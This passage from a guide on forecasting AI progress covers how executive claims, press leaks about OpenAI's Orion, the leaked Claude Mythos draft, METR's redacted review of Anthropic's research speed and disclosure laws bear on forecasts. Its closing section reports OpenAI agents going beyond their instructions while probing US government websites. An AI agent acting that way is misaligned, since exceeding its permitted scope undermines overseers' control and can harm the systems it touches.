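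These motives can overlap in a single remark. Musk's praise for Opus 5.5 promotes a competitor to his own Grok models, but SpaceX also earns money from that competitor's success. According to a SpaceX filing cited by 新智元, the Colossus 2 site is training Grok 5 while also supplying computing to Anthropic, under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Musk's statement that Grok 4.8 could not beat Opus 5.5 is still believable, mainly because it hurt the product he was about to sell.

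### What securities law changes

US securities law makes it easier to sue over a false statement of fact than over a forecast that turns out wrong. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, bans materially false statements in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. It may apply if an executive tells investors that a model has finished pretraining when it hasn't. An investor would have a much weaker case if the executive had predicted that pretraining would finish in March and it finished in June.

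The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 widened that gap. It protects a company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement in either of two main situations:

- The company identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong.
- The investor who sues can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

The second is hard to meet. The Act protects an executive who sincerely expects a model in three weeks, contrary to all experience, even if the executive gave no warning. It doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, from bringing its own case, and it doesn't protect statements about the present.

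Musk's statements about Tesla show the difference. In 2018 he posted that he had "funding secured" to take the company private, a claim about the present. The SEC sued, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, although a jury later cleared him in a private lawsuit. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over his statements about Tesla's self-driving technology.

The protection covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements connected with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Congress left IPOs out because new companies have no public record for investors to compare with their forecasts. A company can still make forecasts during an IPO, and courts may excuse ones that came with clear warnings, but the company can't rely on the Act.

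SpaceX went public some time before Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026. If Musk made his 25 May promise about V9-Medium before the listing, the Act probably didn't protect it. OpenAI was private when Altman made his statements about GPT-5, so the Act didn't protect those either. The lack of protection doesn't seem to have made either man noticeably more careful.

The law has a larger effect on formal documents. A company is liable for a material false statement in its IPO registration document even if the mistake was innocent, so lawyers check the facts closely. A figure for chips or spending in such a document is usually better evidence than the same figure in a post. The risk warnings are much less useful to a forecaster, because lawyers include nearly everything that could go wrong. A warning that the next model may be late appears whether or not anyone expects a delay. Companies say less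 in the weeks around an offering, so sudden silence about a model during that period is weak evidence of trouble.

### When insiders are right and outsiders are wrong

There is a serious case for listening to company leaders even when they benefit from being believed. They see scores, failed experiments and early versions of models months before anyone else, and outsiders sometimes mistake a lack of public evidence for a lack of progress.

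In November 2024, press reports said larger models were bringing smaller improvements, and Altman replied on X that "there is no wall". Five weeks later OpenAI announced o3, and the best models have since followed the faster trend that reasoning models set. The sceptics had a point about pretraining, where OpenAI made little lasting progress for another year. But Altman knew how well RL was working, and a forecaster who dismissed him as a salesman would have missed the most important development of the year. Anthropic likewise had internal results when it confirmed that Mythos existed, and later tests showed a large jump.

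Leaders with bad results can say the same things. Musk was confident about both Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, but only one of those claims proved true. Confidence is more informative when the speaker has finished testing the model, names a result that others can check, and will soon have to release it. Altman's four words met none of these conditions, so a forecaster could reasonably have widened a forecast upwards in response, but not taken them as proof.

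Outsiders can also doubt the wrong claim. In the week that Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the index, John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that he wouldn't say SpaceX and Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. The score was real and Belton's caution was reasonable, because Musk was describing a model customers could already use, while Belton was judging which companies would have the best models next. Within a month, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were at the top of the index.

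## Work back from press reports and leaks to results

Company leaders make claims about unfinished models under their own names. Much of the other news about these models comes from employees who talk to reporters anonymously, and it passes through several people before most readers see it. To use this news, a forecaster has to trace it back to the test or meeting where it began.

### From an internal test to a headline

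Details disappear each time someone passes a result along, even when everyone is honest. In this invented example, an engineer tests a checkpoint in August and the story spreads in November.

| Step | What the reader or listener learns | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's test, August | With 60 per cent of the run done, the model solves 41 per cent of new coding problems. The plan was 50, and the model on sale solves 40. | – |
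| Source, October | The new model is behind plan and hardly better than the current one at coding | The scores and the stage of training |
| Reporter, November | The model has fallen short of the company's hopes, notably in coding | The date and name of the test, which could identify the source |
| Headline | Company's next model disappoints | The limit to coding |
| Other sites | AI progress is slowing | The limit to one model at one company |

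Someone who reads only the last version can't tell that the checkpoint still had 40 per cent of its training to come.

The coverage of Orion, OpenAI's codename for a model it had not yet released, makes the later steps easy to follow. On 9 November 2024 The Information published *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*. Digital Trends quotes its claim that Orion "isn't reliably better than its predecessor" at certain tasks, specifically coding. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) softened this to "might not be reliably better". Futurism strengthened it to no improvement at all. DevX reversed it, telling readers to expect a model reliably better in areas such as coding. The rest of the DevX passage closely follows TechCrunch's, so the writer probably dropped a "not".

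Baselines change in the same way. Bloomberg compared Orion's progress with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but Futurism wrote that Bloomberg had used GPT-3 as the starting point. GPT-3 was older and weaker than GPT-3.5, so the step from it to GPT-4 was larger, and falling short of that step is less of a disappointment.

Secondhand reports also get dates wrong. Bloomberg wrote in November 2024 that OpenAI was unlikely to release Orion until early the next year, but Slashdot's *AI Companies Hit Development Hurdles in Race for Advanced Models* gave the date as "early 2024". Most readers would notice that this date had already passed, but it is harder to notice when a whole article is out of date. Griffin (2025), in *OpenAI GPT-5 is costing $500 Million per training run and still failing*, described Orion as behind schedule on 27 May 2025, three months after OpenAI had released it as GPT-4.5.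 Much of his text matches a Wall Street Journal article from the previous December.

His headline also presents half a billion dollars as the cost of OpenAI's actual runs, while the text says that a six-month run *can* cost that much, based on public and private estimates. A bracketed note in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* does the same. Epoch AI's later estimates of GPT-4.5's pretraining cost were all lower.

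Writers can also add a conclusion that the original figure doesn't support. Gülen (2024), in *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges*, reported that Orion had reached GPT-4's level after 20 per cent of its training. Digital Money Box's *OpenAI’s Orion* combined this with the reported small gains and inferred a plateau. Orion's later gains may have been disappointing, but the 20 per cent figure isn't evidence of that, because a healthy run could produce it too. By the scaling formula given earlier, a model with ten times the compute of a smaller one matches the smaller model's final loss after about 14 per cent of its own training, or somewhat later if its learning rate is still high. Its entire lead over the smaller model comes after that point.

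When a report is retold, the scope of its claims tends to grow the most. The Information's headline was about "GPT" improvements, and its opening lines described a slowdown in the basic models under ChatGPT and similar products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened with the claim that language models seemed to have "hit a ceiling", and extended the slowdown to the entire industry. It cited reports of trouble at Google and Anthropic, and a chart of open models catching up with closed ones on the MMLU exam. The best models already scored so highly on MMLU that it could no longer separate them well.

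### Questions to put to a report

A forecaster should first ask who would know what a report claims. Many employees may see a new model's test scores, but far fewer know what loss the developer predicted. A partner such as Microsoft knows when it expects a model, but perhaps not why the model is late. The phrase "people familiar with the matter" can refer to an engineer who ran a test or an investor who only heard about it.

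The next step is to find out what the source compared the model with. A report may say that a model "fell short" because it was worse than its developer hoped or too expensive to sell, even if it was better than everything on sale.

Bloomberg's article on Orion, which NDTV republished, is unusually informative on these points.

| Question | What Bloomberg gave its readers |
|---|---|
| Who would know? | People familiar with the matter, with no indication of whether they had seen scores |
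| Compared with what? | OpenAI's desired performance, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
| When, and at what stage? | A coding result from late summer, before the initial round of training ended in September |
| The run or the product? | The model partway through post-training, not yet ready for release |
| How many people support each claim? | Two for the missed target, one for the release date |
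| What did the company reply? | OpenAI declined to comment |

The late-summer coding result deserves the most caution. If it came from a checkpoint of the run that ended in September, further training may have improved the model's coding, and post-training almost certainly did. The two sources still considered Orion disappointing in November, so their overall judgement didn't rest on that result alone.

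It also matters whether two reports share a source. The Information's article has three bylines, and Willison (2024) credits Bloomberg's to four other reporters, but one employee can talk to both newsrooms. Even separate sources may have learned about Orion at the same staff meeting, so that both describe one set of results. Details that appear in only one report are a better sign of independence than different bylines. Bloomberg used a different baseline from The Information and gave dates for a test and for the end of initial training, so its reporters probably had some information of their own.

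Articles that collect other reports can make the evidence look broader than it is. For instance, *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former OpenAI employees along with the earlier press reports. It probably adds something new, but one of the two might also have spoken to The Information or the Journal, and they may have left OpenAI before the most recent tests.

A company's denial deserves as close a reading as the report. In October 2024 a press report said Microsoft was preparing to host OpenAI's Orion model as early as November. Altman called it "fake news", and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had no plans to release a model code-named Orion that year. OpenAI did not release it that year. But the spokesperson did not deny that Orion existed, and a careful reader would have become more confident that it did.

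### What three newsrooms reported in late 2024

The Information reported that Orion was better than OpenAI's existing models, but that the improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. According to the report, Orion outperformed earlier models at language tasks such as summarising documents, but less consistently at coding, and it might be more expensive to run. OpenAI employees and researchers blamed a shortage of high-quality text, among other causes. OpenAI had formed a "foundations team" to address the shortage and had trained Orion partly on text written by GPT-4 and o1, its first reasoning model.

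On 13 November Bloomberg reported that Orion had missed OpenAI's target, and that Google and Anthropic were also having problems with new models. Three people said a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Two said Anthropic was having difficulty with Claude 3.5 Opus, the planned top model in its range. One of them said the model beat the older Opus, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost.

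Bloomberg also cited evidence that anyone could check on Anthropic's website, where by October the company had removed wording from some parts that described 3.5 Opus as "coming soon". A spokesperson called this a marketing decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that the company still planned to release the model, but he declined to give a date.

Seetharaman (2024) reported on the project, "officially called GPT-5" and code-named Orion, in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 20 December. According to the article, Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, but each time new problems arose and the results fell short of researchers' hopes. The article reported that Orion was, at best, better than OpenAI's current products, but not by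 enough to justify the cost of running it.

The Journal also described the project's history. In mid-2023 OpenAI tested a new design in a run called Arrakis. Its slow progress suggested that a larger run would take far too long. The company adjusted the design, looked for better data and did smaller runs in early 2024. In May it started another large run, which it expected to last until November. Researchers then found that the data was less varied than they had thought. The smaller runs hadn't revealed the problem, and by then OpenAI had spent too much to start again, so the team added more varied data during training.

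The Journal's timetable doesn't quite match Bloomberg's, in which an initial round of training ended in September. Both could be right if "initial round" meant only the main part of pretraining, or if the run ended early. Neither outlet published enough detail to tell.

### How the claims about Orion turned out

Altman confirmed in February 2025 that Orion was GPT-4.5, and OpenAI released it on the 27th. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) describes how the model compared with others that week.

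| Claim in late 2024 | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A far smaller gain than from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 clearly beat GPT-4o on general knowledge, but only slightly on some other tests | Probably right |
| A smaller step than from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Loss fell by about a third as much | Right on this measure |
| Not reliably better at coding | GPT-4.5 had a lower loss on code, but many early users found it worse at coding than reasoning models | Unclear |
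| No release until early 2025 | Released on 27 February | Right |
| Not good enough to justify its running cost | It cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and OpenAI was unsure whether to keep selling it to developers | Largely right |
| Microsoft expected it around mid-2024 | It came out about eight months after that | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| At least two large training runs | OpenAI has not given a number | Unconfirmed |
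| Officially called GPT-5 | OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 | Probably right about the original plan |

The losses that Pachocki published two years later are the best check on the size of the gain. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and the models in each pair probably share a tokenizer. With the 5 per cent correction used earlier for the tokenizer change, GPT-4.5's improvement over the original GPT-4 would also be about 0.08, but it would still have taken nearly two years.

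In late 2024 OpenAI employees also told reporters that bigger base models in general were bringing smaller gains. The long flat stretch in OpenAI's losses, interrupted only by GPT-4.5, later confirmed this.

GPT-4.5 scored slightly above Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, but it fell short of what OpenAI had hoped for and of what the company's reasoning models could already do. The sources who described it as disappointing and the index can therefore both be right.

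The name GPT-5 caused more confusion than the test results. Two former employees confirmed to Kahn that OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5, but the Journal had reported that executives would decide whether the model deserved the name, largely on gut feeling. The model OpenAI released as GPT-5 in August 2025 combined its GPT and reasoning models and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Anyone who used reports about Orion to forecast GPT-5's ability was therefore relying on evidence from a different training run.

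### What came next at Google and Anthropic

The report about Gemini is the hardest to check, because Google never published the expectations the model supposedly missed. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary in the newsletter The Batch, adds that employees described slower improvement than expected despite more data and processing power. Google released the first Gemini 2.0 model in December 2024, when The Batch had said to expect it.

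If Google did have a serious problem, it didn't last long. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro followed in November. Altman responded to Gemini 3 Pro with a "code red" that moved staff and computing resources to ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI later scored Gemini 3 Pro almost level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Bloomberg correctly reported that Claude 3.5 Opus was delayed. Anthropic never released the model. Its next major releases were Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4 in May.

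The reason Anthropic held back Claude 3.5 Opus is still disputed. In *Scaling Laws*, published in December 2024, Patel, Nishball and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis rejected Bloomberg's account. They wrote that the model had finished training, performed well and improved as much as expected for its size. By their account, Anthropic then used it to write training data and score answers for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was much cheaper to run, and saw no point in selling the larger model.

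Anthropic's loss figures fit part of this story. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the improved version, labelled 3.6 in its figures, have the same base-model loss, so the improvement probably came from post-training, though many kinds of post-training could have produced it. In January 2025 Amodei denied that a larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet, but he may have meant only the first version.

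The two accounts agree more than their tone suggests. Bloomberg's source thought the model improved too little to justify its cost, and Patel and colleagues thought selling it made no economic sense. They disagree about whether the run met Anthropic's technical expectations. Only Anthropic could settle that, by publishing the model's predicted and final losses.

### Why AI progress had not stalled

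The reporting on base models was mostly sound, but many people drew a much larger conclusion from it. In *The AI Wall*, Siegler wrote that OpenAI's competitors seemed to be "hitting the same wall, all at once", though he expected it to be temporary. The headline on Kahn's February 2025 article about OpenAI's change of plan said the company's core strategy had "stopped working".

Capability scores rose faster in this period than before, even though OpenAI's base-model loss hardly changed. *METR Time Horizons* also reports that the length of tasks recent models could complete had been doubling about every three and a half months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate.

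Most of this progress came from a method the reports had already mentioned. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and Bloomberg described it as spending extra time computing before it answered. The Information's follow-up connected the slowdown in GPT models with Altman's decision to prioritise o1 and its successors. On the day the Journal's article appeared, OpenAI announced o3, which was stronger than o1. A reader who followed only Orion would have missed the research programme that soon mattered most.

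Several people objected to the pessimistic reading. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, called The Information's headline "technically correct" but thought casual readers would conclude the opposite of what he was hearing inside the labs. Marketing AI Institute quotes him alongside an OpenAI employee who argued that developers could now scale both training and the computing a model uses to answer. Both were right on the main point. OpenAI had an interest in optimism, but its employee named a specific method, and outsiders could already test an early version of it.

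Patel and colleagues made a similar case in more detail. They argued that developers could gain from using more computing power for RL, synthetic data and longer answers even if pretraining slowed down. They noted that the best model at the time solved only 2 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the benchmark's hardest tier. Patel and colleagues' argument from spending was weaker, because large orders for data centres show only that executives believed in scaling.

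The slowdown in pretraining wasn't permanent either. Anthropic had told Kahn that data shortages were a "solvable problem rather than a fundamental limitation". Anthropic's loss was flat only briefly, so the companies had not all reached the same limit. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026. Raschka had argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become boring, while RL got the attention. OpenAI's figures don't show much improvement in its released base models that year, but they support his view that pretraining could improve further.

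A careful reader in November 2024 could therefore have lowered their forecast for OpenAI's next base model and left their forecast for the best available AI nearly unchanged. Lowering the second forecast would have required evidence that reasoning models were also stalling, and nobody had reported any.

### The leaked Mythos announcement

A leaked document reaches the reader without several of the usual steps in between. On 26 March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Fortune had read a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic had left the draft in a data store that anyone could search.

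Before Anthropic commented, outsiders already had good reasons to think the draft was real. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had found it separately. It was among nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog and had the headings and publication date of a finished web page. After Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company blocked public access to the files and blamed "human error" in setting up its publishing software.

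Unlike most anonymous reports, the draft gave both a stage of training (Anthropic had finished training Mythos) and a baseline (Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model on sale).

| Subject | Leaked draft | Anthropic's statement to Fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training complete, with a small early-access release planned | In testing with early-access customers |
| Ability | "Dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity | "A step change" and its most capable model so far |
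| Cybersecurity | Far ahead of any other AI model | "Meaningful advances", with no comparison to rivals |
| Size and cost | Larger than the Opus models and expensive to run | No details |

Together, the leak and the reply established that a finished, larger model existed and that Anthropic thought it was much better. Fortune's article gives no scores from either, so they don't show how much better. Anthropic didn't choose when the draft leaked, which removes one reason for suspicion, but it still wrote the draft as marketing copy to impress customers. The draft's warnings about cyberattacks could be both sincere and good advertising.

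The plans in a draft may also change. This one used the name Capybara for a new tier above Opus, and Capybara and Mythos seemed to refer to the same underlying model. Anthropic later used the name Mythos for the whole family. Anyone who counted Capybara and Mythos as two models would have overestimated how many were coming.

Later evidence broadly supported the draft. Mythos scored above the trend on agentic coding (long programming tasks that a model does by itself), and dprkay's version of METR's chart shows a substantial jump when the Mythos family arrived. Mythos also cost about five times as much as Opus, which fits the draft's description of a larger, more expensive model. The jump looked smaller when compared with the whole industry, because Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index and was partly catching up. "Step change" was a fair description of Anthropic's own progress, but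 weaker evidence of how fast the industry would improve.

The leak was more useful to a forecaster than the reports on Orion had been, mainly because the company had to respond to a specific text. It also concerned a model that was nearly ready, as did Musk's most accurate claims. An equally authentic draft written halfway through training would have deserved much less trust.

### A codename with little behind it

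In August 2026 a rumour circulated about an OpenAI model codenamed "Doug". A codename is much weaker evidence than a draft announcement, because it doesn't reveal the model's size, stage of training or performance.

Doug could be one of at least three models that OpenAI has since released or mentioned. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by early September, so OpenAI would have been testing it in August. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November. If gw is right that its base model came five or six months after Spud's, pretraining probably ended around August or September. OpenAI's chart of 22 November also includes a model with a loss of 0.732, labelled only as internal. The timing of the rumour isn't enough to tell which of these is Doug, and Doug could also be a run that OpenAI abandoned or hasn't finished.

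OpenAI's chief executive identified the earlier codename Orion as GPT-4.5, which settled the matter. In December 2025 Fortune, citing The Information, linked another codename, Garlic, to GPT-5.2, which was good evidence but weaker than a statement from OpenAI. Matching Doug to a product without either kind of evidence is guesswork.

For now, the rumour shouldn't change a forecast of OpenAI's abilities, because it was already safe to assume that the company had an unreleased model in August. The published loss of 0.732 is much better evidence of how strong its next base model may be.

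## Use evidence from evaluators and regulators with inside access

Leaks and anonymous sources give outsiders fragments that someone chose to share or let slip. An independent evaluator working inside a company can ask which test was run, at what stage of training and with what score, and can question the people who ran it. Regulators can demand some of the same information by law. But most of what evaluators and regulators learn stays confidential, so the public usually gets only their conclusions and has to decide how far to trust them.

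Even with limited access, an outside evaluator can find flaws in the evidence for a company's claim. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with additional non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer, and that the survey was too small to be strong evidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion partly on its own tests of the model.

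In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

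### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

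METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its main public evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

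The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its analysis, for example by assuming a different spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With an old rate of 15 points a year, that range implies a gain of 8 to 22 points in the next six months.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The difference would also fit nostalgebraist's argument that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI. The ratio is sensitive to the rate estimated for the early period. If that rate was 18 points a year, the same recent progress is only 1.6 times as fast.

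Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

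Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number. In informal polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't contradict the estimate of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that ability depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. She then assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work and on compute for experiments:

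Rate of new methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. This is close to the staff's 12, but both numbers are rough, and a different formula would give a different answer.

### What the unreleased models added

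METR saw scores for several models that Anthropic had not released, including one that finished training in October. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to run the models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results. These results are still much better evidence than a leaked score, because METR could ask how Anthropic had measured them. But an evaluator who works from a company's records may miss faults in its tests.

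METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so released and unreleased models can be compared on one timeline. Mowshowitz notes that the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with a Haiku model. He uses this increase as evidence for his view that Mythos was more than a single jump.

A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. When dprkay refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster progress began ten weeks after Mythos. The old rate was 15 points a year, so rates 1.65 and 1.9 times as fast would differ by only about 2 points after six months, and one more model is unlikely to settle the question.

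An unreleased model may also differ only slightly from a public one. Two of the unreleased models on the chart share dates with public models, and dprkay takes them to be other checkpoints of the same pretrained models. Their scores differ from the public ones by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. But the gap of about 7 points that Lifland pointed out in December equals about twelve weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate. A forecaster who sees only public models should therefore assume that Anthropic's best internal model can be around three months ahead.

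### How to use a report whose best evidence is missing

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and what METR called key intermediate measures.

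It helps to separate METR's conclusions by how much of the support readers can see.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast | The chart, and public models' scores | As a measurement, with 1.1 to 2.9 as the range |
| Faster growth in compute was not the cause | Very little | As a confident expert judgement |
| AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration | Some interview quotations | As an informed guess |
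| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration | Almost nothing, because Anthropic redacted the analysis | As a reason to widen a forecast upwards |

McCandlish later said that most 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which fits METR's view of compute. But this claim also comes from Anthropic, and it doesn't include a growth rate.

The hidden evidence may be no stronger than the published evidence, and it may support a different conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying a stronger case than it was allowed to make. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears in the report only as a "[redacted non-AI factor]". Anthropic's redactions therefore hid at least one rival explanation, so they didn't only weaken the case that AI was responsible.

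The evaluator's independence matters more when readers can't check its evidence. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to hold back.

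Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Midway through the work, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the cancellation isn't evidence of a bad result. But a forecaster can't treat the lack of a finding as reassurance, even though Anthropic now proposes to publish figures on compute allocation.

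Later articles about the assessment aren't separate evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and AP (2026) both report METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR, but she wasn't involved in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. She compared the findings with Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. She concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed that threshold.

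Anthropic's share registration document is better corroboration because the company is liable for material false statements in it. Anthropic wrote there that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR went a little further in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It had read the private version of the report and thought Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

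McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could put the full report before people the company didn't choose. Giving a second evaluator the same access would be a less confrontational way to test METR's judgement, especially on the estimate of 80 per cent.

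### What the law makes developers reveal

An evaluator such as METR needs a developer's invitation to get inside access, but some disclosures are compulsory. The main rules in Europe and the United States require developers to disclose more to authorities than to the public, and none requires them to publish how a current run is going.

| Rule | When the information is due | Who receives it | What the public sees |
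|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notice of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will reach it | European Commission | The model's name on a list |
| California's SB 53: report on a new model above 10²⁶ FLOP | By the time of release | The public | The report, possibly with redactions |
| SB 53: summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing directly |
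| SB 53: report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The same office, or another suitable authority in an emergency | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| US government testing | Up to 30 days before release, under a voluntary framework | Federal government | No regular disclosure |

The EU notice comes early enough to be useful to a forecaster who could see it. A run like the earlier example, with 100,000 H100s and a total of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, passes 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day, and the developer would normally have known from its plans that it would cross that threshold. But the notice doesn't have to become public when the Commission receives it, and a forecaster can't tell much from the crossing about whether the run will end at twice that size or thirty times.

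The Commission can ask for more, including the number of parameters, the training time and the total compute. It has to protect trade secrets, so outsiders shouldn't expect to see these figures. The Act covers models that a company puts on the EU market. Outsiders know least about models that a developer uses only for its own research, and the developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover them.

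SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. Its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP counts compute used for later fine-tuning and RL as well as the original run. If McCandlish's figures are right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were too small to require a report under this law, although some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic publishes detailed reports anyway, but a developer that preferred to disclose little could train an efficient model that stays below the threshold.

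The law's heavier duties, including the summaries of internal use, apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California could learn about a powerful model from these summaries months before its release. But the summaries concern catastrophic risk, and a developer need not mention that a model is late or weaker than planned. When a company redacts a document it must publish, it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can recover what was removed.

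Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a serious danger from catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. From 2027, the public gets an anonymised yearly summary of these reports. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they protect people who go public in a few situations, such as when there is an imminent danger. SB 53 does not protect an engineer who tells a reporter that the next model is disappointing, which is one reason such sources stay anonymous.

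The US government once planned to collect information about training runs before they finished. A 2023 executive order required developers to report planned and current runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

The voluntary framework in the table dates from a June 2026 order, which disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In November The Information reported that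 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

When a finished model is late, forecasters should consider that a government review may be the cause. A review can delay a good model as easily as a weak one, and neither the company nor the government has to explain the delay.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and Brockman. According to The Rupture Brief, they wrote that in September the company had temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

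OpenAI announced the pause at the time, so it didn't invent the story for the essay. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported on 26 September that the decision came hours after the company disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

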